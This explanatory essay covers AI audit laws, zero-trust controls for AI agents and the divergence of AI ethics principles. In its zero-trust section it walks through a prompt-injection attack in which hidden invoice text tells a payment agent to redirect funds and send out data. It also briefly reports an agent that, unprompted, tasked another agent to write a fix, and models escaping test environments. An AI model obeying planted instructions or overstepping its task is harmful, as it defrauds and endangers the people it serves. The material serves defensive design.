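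Security agencies have admitted that methods for evaluating AI agents are immature. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and five partner agencies released joint guidance on these agents (CISA, 2026). In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, they advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until evaluation methods and standards mature, and to put containment and reversibility before efficiency. A law that now required proof that AI agents are harmless would in effect ban them.

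A supporter could accept that consequence and ask why the public should bear the risk of a product that nobody can show is safe while the developer collects the revenue. But this defense leaves out what people lose when a useful product stays off the market. A diagnostic system that would save lives helps nobody while its developer tries to prove that it will cause no harm. Large companies could also afford the proof more easily than small ones, which is the same complaint the groups made about audits.

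The framework is more moderate than its slogan. By the groups' own account, a drug company must identify foreseeable risks and show that the benefits outweigh them, which is less demanding than proving that a drug does no harm. The groups ask AI developers to document how they look for reasonably foreseeable harms, to propose ways of reducing them "where that is possible", and to demonstrate that the system works as advertised. The bank could do all of this for its scoring model. The framework leaves regulators to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

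### Independent testing in 2026

American policy has moved towards outside checks since 2023, but it still mostly puts trust before verification. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, explains that California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law's supporters argue that the companies have much of the expertise and that regulators need more evidence before they can write good rules. The advocacy groups would reply that this gives companies the benefit of the doubt where it matters most.

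Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual audits by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a computing power threshold. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

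NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit checks companies against their own standards, so a developer that promises less has less to fear. Passing the audit does not establish that a model is harmless, and a model can go on sale before any auditor has seen it. The developer hires the auditor, although DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law has provisions on the auditor's independence and access to materials. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

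Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors with accounting firms, which stake their reputation on every audit they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but also that this risk did not stop a leading firm from signing.

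Other states are working out who may audit AI systems. CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two bills in September, one on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and the other creating a register of AI auditors. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers.

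Federal testing remains voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the government asks developers for access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The White House finalised a framework for these tests in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes using assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on developers' money. However, these centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check.

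In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommended that developers work with independent external auditors and evaluators. The guidance came after models from several companies had broken out of test environments and into real organisations' systems. This recommendation, like the many others in the document, is voluntary. It may also be hard to follow well, because there are few evaluators to choose from. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, instead of hiring established cybersecurity firms. Johnson also reports that two days before the guidance appeared, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration for mandatory standards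 and independent testing.

Massachusetts could become the first state to require independent tests of the models themselves, whereas Illinois requires audits of the companies' compliance. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision the state Senate passed in July that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version does not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January 2027.

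## How zero trust is applied to AI agents

Laws on audits and testing mostly apply to the companies that develop AI models, so a bank that uses a model has to decide for itself how much the model may do. This was easy for the scoring model, which only returns a number. But suppose the bank also has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent opens invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier, compares the amount with the order and sends instructions to the payment system.

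For this job the agent needs credentials, chooses its own tools and reads text from outsiders. This combination is risky because of how agents work. An agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model writes a request such as "look up supplier 318", and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in the small print of an invoice, and the model may follow it because the invoice and the bank's instructions reach the model in the same stream of text.

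The same arrangement gives security engineers a good place for a checkpoint. The model can only output a request to use a tool, so a gateway between the model and its tools can block that request.

Zero trust became standard advice for agents within about six months. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agents on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Campbell's *Zero Trust for AI Systems* and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) were published on the same day in February, followed by Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* in March and Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) in May.

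Some companies already depend on these controls. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) reports that an internal agent system wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic as of July 2026. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says this is safe mainly because the agents run on temporary machines without access to production keys, and a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

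### An identity for each agent

The easiest way to connect the payment agent would be to give it a clerk's login. But if the bank's records then showed the clerk paying an invoice at 3 a.m., nobody could tell whether the clerk, the agent or a thief with her password had paid it. Anthropic's guide calls this an "attribution gap", according to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026).

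*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies, including CISA, recommends that developers give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. At the bank, the agent's software would hold a private key and use it to sign a fresh message whenever it contacted the payment system. The payment system would check the signature against a register of approved agents and refuse any agent not on it. An impostor that copied an approved agent's name would fail this check because it could not produce a valid signature without the private key.

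Clinton recommends that an agent either have its own account for a single job or work under the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and responsible for the result. He warns against arrangements in between, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that person isn't watching.

Campbell would also tie the agent's identity to a hash of its model's weights, a short value computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The payment system could then detect that someone had replaced the model. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see the weights, so it would have to rely on the developer for the hash.

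### Permissions that end with the task

After identifying an agent, the bank must still decide what it may do and for how long. Campbell proposes a signed digital pass, the Agent Delegation Token, which lists the tools an agent may use, the records it may use them on, how often it may do so, and which actions need a person's approval. The token lasts at most an hour. For one invoice, the bank might issue a token that lets the agent read the invoice and the supplier's record, and request a single payment of up to €10,000 within ten minutes.

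The token's contents follow from a simple rule:

allowed actions = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The sign ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. The accounts manager who assigns the job may be allowed to change a supplier's bank details, but paying an invoice doesn't require that, so the token doesn't include that permission. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, Campbell's design can limit the second agent to a smaller set of permissions and forbid it to pass them on.

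Short-lived tokens replace permanent passwords and keys, which an intruder can steal once and use for months. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide no longer accepts permanent keys even at its lowest tier, because an attacker with an AI model would find them quickly.

### Least agency

Least privilege alone would still leave the payment agent with a lot of freedom, because a tool that pays any amount to any account could count as a permission it needs to pay invoices. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of least agency as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. The bank could apply this principle by replacing the general payment tool with one that accepts only an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software would take the account number from the supplier's record, so the agent would never choose where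 the money goes.

Clinton similarly says that if a company's worst fear is an agent deleting the production database, it should remove the delete command from the agent's tools. Anthropic's guide also limits how often an agent may call a tool, according to the news site ForkLog.

An episode at Anthropic shows why such limits shouldn't depend on what a model seems able to do. The company had an agent that helped with security incidents by reading logs, posting in the chat system Slack and drafting reports. In November 2025, the company moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, with no human present, the agent found the cause and asked a second agent over Slack to write a fix, which nobody had told it to do or planned for. The second agent could only submit code for approval, so the fix still had to wait for a human reviewer.

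### A check on every tool call

Each time the agent requests a tool, the enforcement point holds the request and a policy engine decides whether to allow it. For a payment, the rule might be:

allow = valid identity ∧ valid token ∧ permitted tool ∧ (amount ≤ €10,000) ∧ (account = account on file)

Tidjon and Khomh's gates could not work because nobody could compute a value for properties such as well-being. The bank's computers can evaluate every term in this rule. Zero trust is therefore much easier to apply to an agent's actions than to a model's ethical qualities, although the rule establishes much less.

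The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central decision point to check every request while the agent is running. In their hypothetical example, a company checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using the old approvals to access customers' accounts. Checking each request would have given the company a chance to stop this.

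The bank could also scan each invoice for planted instructions before the agent reads it. Campbell points out that such filters are probabilistic, so they can miss an attack, and that they add delay. Comparing account numbers largely avoids both problems.

### Isolation and protected memory

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do if it misbehaves or an attacker takes control of it. The bank would run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with access only to what the job requires. Clinton's rule is that the sandbox should never hold a credential worth stealing. In one of Anthropic's products, the agent sends its request to a separate program, which adds the real credential and forwards the request. All outgoing traffic passes through another checkpoint that allows only approved destinations, so an agent that has read a malicious document has fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

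The payment system itself should also reject requests from any caller not named in its policy. Pomerium reports that Anthropic's guide treats this as the main form of isolation, with network segmentation as a backup.

Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the virtual machine around one of its agents kept out customers' security software. Administrators can collect the agent's logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

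Memory needs separate protection because many agents keep notes from one session to the next. If a planted instruction gets into those notes, the agent reads it again every time it starts, even after the bank has deleted the invoice it came from. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) recommends treating memory as a security boundary, recording where each item came from, and letting users control what the agent keeps. The bank could let the agent remember that a supplier usually invoices on the first of the month, but require it to look up account numbers in the supplier database every time.

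### Human approval and logs

The joint guidance requires human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

Approval works badly when people have to give it too often. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic responded by letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox, which cut the number of requests by 84 percent. The bank could similarly ask a clerk to approve only payments to new suppliers, changes of bank details and amounts above €10,000. If that leaves 40 payments out of 1,000 a month, she has time to phone each supplier.

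Logs record what the agent read, which tools it requested and what the policy engine decided. Under the joint guidance, agents could not write to their own logs, and a person would have to review any request to delete a log before it went ahead. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the logs can show which invoice caused it, and the bank can then search other invoices for the same text. Anthropic's guide, as Pomerium quotes it, advises companies to "automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions". For example, a model could collect the evidence, while a person would decide whether to shut down the payment system.

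### An invoice with planted instructions

For this example, suppose the agent has a general payment tool that accepts any account number. Supplier 318, which sells paper to the bank, sends a genuine invoice for €4,800. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's email adds a paragraph to the invoice in white type on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that the supplier has a new bank account and instructs the agent to update the supplier's record, pay the invoice to the new account, remember the new number, and email a list of recent payments to an outside address. The bank's filter misses the paragraph, and the agent tries to follow all the instructions.

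| What the agent tries to do | What the check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the bank's systems | The agent's signature with the register of agents | Allowed, because this is the bank's own agent |
| Change the supplier's account number | The request with the token, which only allows reading the record | Refused |
| Pay €4,800 to the new account | The new account with the account on file | Refused and sent to a clerk |
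| Save the new number in memory | The type of note with the rule against storing account numbers | Refused |
| Email the list of payments | The address with the list of approved destinations | Refused |

The clerk phones the supplier on the number the bank already has, learns that the account hasn't changed, and reports the attack. The identity check didn't help because the attacker never impersonated the agent. The subtitle of a critical essay, *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents: Authenticated, Sandboxed, and Still Dangerous*, describes this agent well.

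The policy engine could approve the €4,800 payment if the bank had carelessly allowed the agent to edit supplier records. The agent could replace the account number before requesting the payment, and the policy engine would then find that the new account matches the record. The joint guidance describes a similar case, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the agent's logs look legitimate. The guidance calls such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

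A dishonest supplier could succeed even against careful permissions. Suppose the planted text says that head office has approved a €900 surcharge and that the agent should mark the invoice as matching the order. The agent then requests a payment of €5,700 to the account on file. The agent, the token and the account are all valid, and the amount is below €10,000. The policy engine will approve the payment if it relies on the agent's statement that the invoice matches, but will refuse it if it checks the order itself, which is for €4,800.

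Approval can fail in the same way. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary, "supplier confirmed the new account by phone", may approve a payment she would have stopped if she had compared the invoice with the supplier's record. Each of these checks works only if it compares the request with information the attacker could not change.

### How the main frameworks compare

The frameworks largely agree on the controls but differ in how strictly they require them and in who could make money from them.

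| Framework | Main requirement | Who could sell products from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Controls in three tiers, introduced in eight phases | Anthropic and many security companies |
| Microsoft | Verify explicitly, apply least privilege and assume breach | Microsoft and its partners |
| OWASP | Least agency, alongside a list of ten risks | Security companies that help customers address the risks |
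| *Zero Trust for AI Systems* | Separate authorisation for each tool call, with short-lived tokens | Makers of identity and policy software, though Campbell declares no outside funding or conflict of interest |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only, with a check on every request | Security companies, but not the agencies themselves |

Anthropic's page lists three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, and matches them to an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. Pomerium uses the names Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so a company that claims to meet the "Advanced" tier could mean Anthropic's second tier or Pomerium's third.

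According to Pomerium, the guide requires a new permission check for every action only at the highest tier. The joint guidance and Campbell recommend checking every action, without tiers. The difference could matter a great deal to the bank, because if the agent pays 200 invoices in a session and the planted text is in the fortieth, a permission check at the start of the session comes too early to catch it.

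Microsoft's reference architecture shows how access controls, continuous verification, monitoring and governance fit together around an AI system. The company also offers a workshop covering 700 security controls for AI and ordinary IT, and in June 2026 it added automated checks of customers' AI security. By default, however, the system grants every access token an agent requests, according to Microsoft's product documentation. Microsoft says that customers who run agents without a policy to block unapproved ones have "no enforcement boundary" on what those agents can access. A bank could therefore buy the product and still lack zero trust for its agents until it wrote such a policy.

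Campbell specifies permissions most precisely, down to the fields in each token, but calls the architecture conceptual and reports no tests of it in use. OWASP's principle is easier to adopt because it needs no particular technology, but it requires more judgement because the bank has to decide how much autonomy its payment agent needs.

The joint guidance is the strictest about what agents should do. It advises organisations never to give them broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays invoices without approval would be unlikely to qualify, though one that sorts them for a clerk might. The agencies also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, such as dropping a process that adds little value. In the bank's case, ordinary software could pay every invoice that exactly matches an order, without a language model. The limits on access and tasks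 were still in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), when it was last modified in September 2026.

Clinton, by contrast, argues that refusing to approve agents leads employees to use them in secret, without monitoring or an off switch, and that companies should accept risks they have measured and limited. Anthropic earns money when companies use more agents, so it has an interest in this advice. The agencies have no product to sell, but they also lose nothing if a bank keeps paying clerks for work an agent could do safely. Their caution seems right for payments, because the bank can keep most of the savings by having the agent prepare payments and a clerk or ordinary software release them.

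### Old practice and a useful test

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls Anthropic's guide a commercial because it names no authors and cites no sources. The guide's implementation section covers unique identities, temporary access, input checks and other established practices without crediting the people who developed them, and adds notes about Anthropic's product Claude Code. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* also identifies a factual error in the guide, which says that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. That year is a Defense Department deadline for 91 specific activities, while civilian agencies had a first set of goals for 2024.

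The critic calls the security content competent, and the complaint about credit doesn't show that the controls are weak. If anything, their age helps the bank, which may already own most of the tools. But Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the guide, and so do other vendors. Veeam's *Anthropic Just Wrote the Case for Data & AI Trust* jokes that parts of the guide read "like I slipped the author $20 to write Veeam's positioning". Varonis' *Zero Trust for AI Agents* calls the framework sound and presents enforcement, which Varonis sells, as the next problem.

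The critic accepts least agency as a sensible extension of least privilege. The critic also praises the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious, which Sean Connelly, a co-author of NIST's zero trust architecture, had singled out. Tedious controls used to protect companies because human attackers gave up, but software can keep trying. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, argues that 10,000 attempts take an attacker with AI little more effort than ten. Controls that pass the test include expiring tokens and the absence of a network connection. AppGate's *Impossible, Not Tedious* already uses the test to market a network product.

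The critic's one doubt is that attackers also have to pay for their AI models. If each attempt costs €0.05, for example, and one in 1,000 gets past the bank's filter, a success costs the attacker €50 on average. That is worth spending to steal a €4,800 payment but not to steal €20 at most, so tedious controls may still protect things of little value.

In the invoice example, the test favours the read-only token and the comparison of account numbers. An attacker can reword the planted paragraph until the filter misses it, but no wording will make a fixed rule accept a different account, provided the software has no flaw and the record is correct. Human approval fails the test, because a clerk who refuses nine false requests may approve the tenth. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide still requires approval for consequential actions. The bank would be unwise to drop it, because a clerk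 who phones the supplier might learn that the paper never arrived, which none of the automatic checks in this example would have caught.

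## Whether the lists of principles agree and can be applied

A gateway can check an account number, but to decide what makes a loan model fair or transparent, the bank would have to turn to the lists of principles. If the lists agree, the bank can work from any respectable one, but if they disagree, a model could count as trustworthy in one country and as biased in another.

### Counting the principles

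Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made one of the most thorough comparisons of AI guidelines. They looked through web pages that collect links to guidelines, searched Google for six phrases such as "ethical AI", and then checked the references in the documents they found. By April 2019 they had 84 documents from governments, companies, universities and others. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into 11 principles.

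| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the words counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, diversity, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
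| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues call this an emerging convergence, but they found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom and what they covered, and how to put them into practice. The sample was also limited to five languages and skewed toward the United States and the United Kingdom, which supplied 34 of the documents. No African or South American country had one of its own.

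Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, whereas Jobin and colleagues had found justice and fairness in 81 percent of theirs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a sample of prominent documents probably leaves out many short company statements. The amount of agreement a study finds also depends on how it groups terms, since broader themes are easier to match.

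### A keyword search across six continents

Tidjon and Khomh based their 12 properties on their own survey of 100 reports published between 2017 and 2022. They used search patterns in Excel to find words such as "fair", "secure" and "transparent". Transparency came up most often, and human rights and privacy appeared on every continent.

They found that the words overlap considerably in meaning. In their view, "human-centred" includes human dignity and human rights, justice includes equity, and well-being includes both beneficence and non-maleficence. They also reported that some principles were missing from all the lists from certain continents, and concluded that governments and organisations perceive trustworthy AI differently. But the lists they reproduce often contain something close to the missing principle.

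| Continent | Principles reported missing | Related wording in the lists they reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| South America | Explainability, accountability, safety | Colombia: "Explanation", "Responsibility", "Security" |
| Oceania | Responsibility, inclusiveness, sustainability | Australia: "Accountability", "environmental wellbeing" |
| Africa | Explainability, accountability, sustainability | South Africa: "socially-responsible AI" |
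| Asia | Sustainability | Nothing close in the lists from India, Israel and Dubai |

A list can therefore include a principle without using the word searched for. The search pattern for explainability was "Explainab", which cannot match Colombia's "Explanation". Translation adds to the problem because the Spanish word *seguridad* means both safety and security.

The paper also contradicts itself. It reports the principle of safety as present in South America in one passage and missing there in another, and it does the same with responsibility and inclusiveness in Oceania. Its table of examples includes one American list and one Indian list twice. This may be only a printing error, since a companion study, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), counts five principles for India, the same number as in a single copy of the Indian list.

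The companion study covers the same countries and shows how little evidence came from some continents. Of its 521 keyword occurrences, 167 came from the United States, 14 from South America (Chile and Colombia) and six from Africa (all from South Africa). These totals match the one South African list and the two South American lists that Tidjon and Khomh reproduce. If they had no other lists, "accountability is missing in Africa" means that one South African research institute did not use the word. The 8.25 percent error margin they give for their sample cannot support a conclusion about a continent with one document.

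The survey is better evidence that the vocabulary varies than that continents hold different values. For the bank, the difficulty is applying the lists. Four gaps separate a principle from a decision about the bank's loan model.

### One word with several meanings

Two governments can both demand unbiased AI but mean different things by it. The EU's guidelines group diversity, non-discrimination and fairness into one requirement, under which developers should avoid unfair bias. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), also aims to promote "trustworthy AI", but it describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an "existential threat to reliable AI".

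The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

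Suppose an AI system draws almost only white men when asked for pictures of bank managers. A developer following the EU's guidelines would have reason to treat this as unfair bias and might instruct the model to vary the managers' race and sex. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, so an American official could regard that instruction itself as biased. Neither text specifies whether the pictures should match today's managers, the whole population or something else.

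The order and the EU's guidelines do overlap. The order opposes discrimination by race or sex, and the guidelines call for accuracy. Nobody applying either would defend the model the order gives as an example, which changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order also applies only to what the federal government buys, and vendors can meet its neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model. A company could therefore sell in both markets, perhaps with different settings, even though "unbiased" would still mean something different in each.

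Officials have had trouble turning the order into contracts. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard clause:

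- **March 2026.** Contractors had to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their AI complied. The draft named DEI as an example of ideological dogma.
- **June 2026.** Contractors simply had to "ensure" compliance, which Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, identify as the one area where the new draft was stricter. The reference to DEI was gone.
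- **September 2026.** The version GSA issued mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026, though GSA still plans formal rulemaking. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon official sent acquisition leaders contract templates the next day and told them that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. So the order remains in force, but two large federal buyers now word it differently.

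In Europe, the fairness requirement in the guidelines is still non-binding, and the AI Act's duties on biased data will not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The OMB memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, although the order has no end date.

### Several words for one thing

Jobin and colleagues count responsibility and accountability as one principle, while Tidjon and Khomh list them separately among the 12 properties. A bank using the longer list would have to pass a check for each, and would probably name the manager who answers for the model as evidence for both. An auditor might then think this bank had met one more requirement than a bank that used the shorter list.

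A glossary could fix much of this, but merging terms has its own risks. Tidjon and Khomh treat beneficence and non-maleficence as nearly the same, but medical ethics has good reasons for keeping them apart. A bank that lends only to people with large savings will push very few families into debt, but it does no good for the people who most need a loan. Jobin and colleagues found the principle of avoiding harm in 60 documents and that of doing good in only 41, a difference that disappears if both count as "well-being".

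Documents that use the same word may still disagree about whom it applies to. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely define responsibility, and that they variously assign it to developers, designers, institutions or industry as a whole. One suggests holding AI itself accountable in a human-like way, while several others insist that only people can be responsible. Defining the word would not settle that dispute, because it concerns who should bear the consequences when something goes wrong.

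### Principles that conflict, with no rule of priority

Jobin and colleagues describe a conflict between fairness and privacy. Developers often need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias from a model, but respecting privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data, including the right to withhold it.

For example, suppose the bank wants to know whether its model is wrong more often about a small ethnic minority. It has records of 400 past borrowers from that group, and the model was wrong about 10 percent of them. The bank can then estimate the true error rate to within about 3 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. If three-quarters of these borrowers refuse to let the bank use their records, only 100 records remain and the margin grows to about 6 points. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 percent of the minority in the remaining records and 6 percent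 of everyone else. Because the bank respected the borrowers' privacy, it can no longer tell whether the model treats the minority worse or the difference is due to chance.

A list that names both principles gives the bank no way to choose between them. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents don't make clear which principles should come first or how to resolve conflicts. They also found that the documents conflict over harm. Some require developers to avoid it in all circumstances, while others call for weighing risks against benefits. Under the stricter rule, the bank could make almost no loans, because any loan might harm someone.

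Fairness can even conflict with itself, because some mathematical measures of it usually can't be satisfied together. A fixed ranking of the principles wouldn't resolve this and would probably lead to bad decisions elsewhere. If privacy always came before safety, a hospital could not look up an unconscious patient's allergies. Under the better lists, whoever knows the case weighs the principles and records the reasons. This is sensible, but two banks could carefully follow the same list and reach opposite decisions about the 400 borrowers.

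### Principles with no test

Dignity appears in 13 of the 84 documents. According to Jobin and colleagues, none defines it, except that one specifies that it belongs to humans and not to robots. One document associates dignity with people knowing when they are dealing with a machine, which a bank could check. But the same document connects dignity with avoiding automated classification, and a credit-scoring model's purpose is to classify people automatically.

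The American principle of ideological neutrality is closer to having a test. In a memo, OMB suggests that agencies could ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations that use paired prompts on political topics. A vendor might ask its model for 100 speeches in favour of a Republican policy and 100 in favour of a Democratic one, and count the refusals. But the memo sets no limit on the difference, so an agency couldn't use it to decide whether two refusals in the first group and nine in the second would be acceptable.

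The evaluations are also optional. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, help for users and a way to report bad outputs, but an agency requests bias results only if it decides it needs them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. But the memo spares vendors from revealing their models' weights, and it lets an agency ask for less when little is at stake, as with a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents and has few occasions to be partisan.

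GSA's clause gives the government more power to test models without clarifying the standard they must meet. The government may run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she doesn't know exactly what the phrase means. She supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label any content "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Contractors also cannot check their models in advance against an unwritten standard.

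### Why principles work better in medicine

Many AI lists resemble the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Doctors manage to work with these even though they are vague and sometimes conflict. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers cannot expect the same success, because AI lacks four things that make the principles work in medicine.

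- **Common aims.** A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. The bank's data scientist works for the bank, which may profit from a loan that the applicant will regret.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and their codes record some of the answers. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
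- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and review boards that turn principles into decisions about particular patients. AI has few established ways of doing this.
- **Accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly can lose her licence. A data scientist has no licence to lose and can take a job at another bank.

Mittelstadt wanted to keep principles. His proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, since individual engineers rarely control what their employer builds.

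The argument about accountability is somewhat weaker than it was in 2019, because the AI Act will let regulators fine the bank, which probably matters more than punishing its data scientist. The lack of common aims is harder to remedy, since no law can make the bank want what the applicant wants. But grocers don't share all their customers' aims either, and most food is safe to eat. Inspectors can check a refrigerator's temperature and count the bacteria in milk, so they don't have to rely on the grocer's sense of duty. Outside enforcement can replace professional ethics where there is something definite to enforce, so the lack of tests is more serious for AI than it would be for medicine.

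### Acceptable risk is not the same as trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. In effect, the Act treats a high-risk system as trustworthy when experts consider its remaining risks acceptable. They find this too simple because trust comes in degrees, changes with experience, and depends on what people think of the institutions involved. They therefore doubt that a conformity assessment will produce trust.

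An official could reply that public opinion is irrelevant, because the assessment is meant to establish how much trust a model deserves, and a model can deserve trust even if nobody trusts it.

That reply answers the complaint about public trust but doesn't show that acceptable risk is the right measure of trustworthiness. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 2 percent of applicants, and regulators accept this because it makes loans cheaper for everyone else. Their decision may be reasonable, but it is a judgment about society as a whole and gives an applicant in the 2 percent no reason to rely on the model. A quick appeal to a person who can overturn the score might give her one. The appeal would barely change the overall risk but would greatly affect whether the bank deserves her trust.

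### Four worldviews

Better drafting would not end these disputes if people want different things from the word "trustworthy". *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, takes this view. It draws on a discussion among the leaders of the university's institutes, who came from different disciplines, and traces the lack of an agreed definition to four worldviews:

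- **Technocratic.** Trust is a matter of measurement. Someone with this view would ask for the loan model's error rates.
- **Relational.** Trust depends on agency and a social contract. The question for the bank might be whether applicants had any say in how it uses the model.
- **Critical.** Trust cannot be separated from power, so it matters who profits from the model and who can refuse it.
- **Pragmatic.** Trust comes from ordinary, everyday checking, such as whether the model has worked for people in a similar position.

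The paper calls trust a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for something that several groups use together while each understands it differently. It recommends a framework that acknowledges that the worldviews contradict each other instead of choosing one of them.

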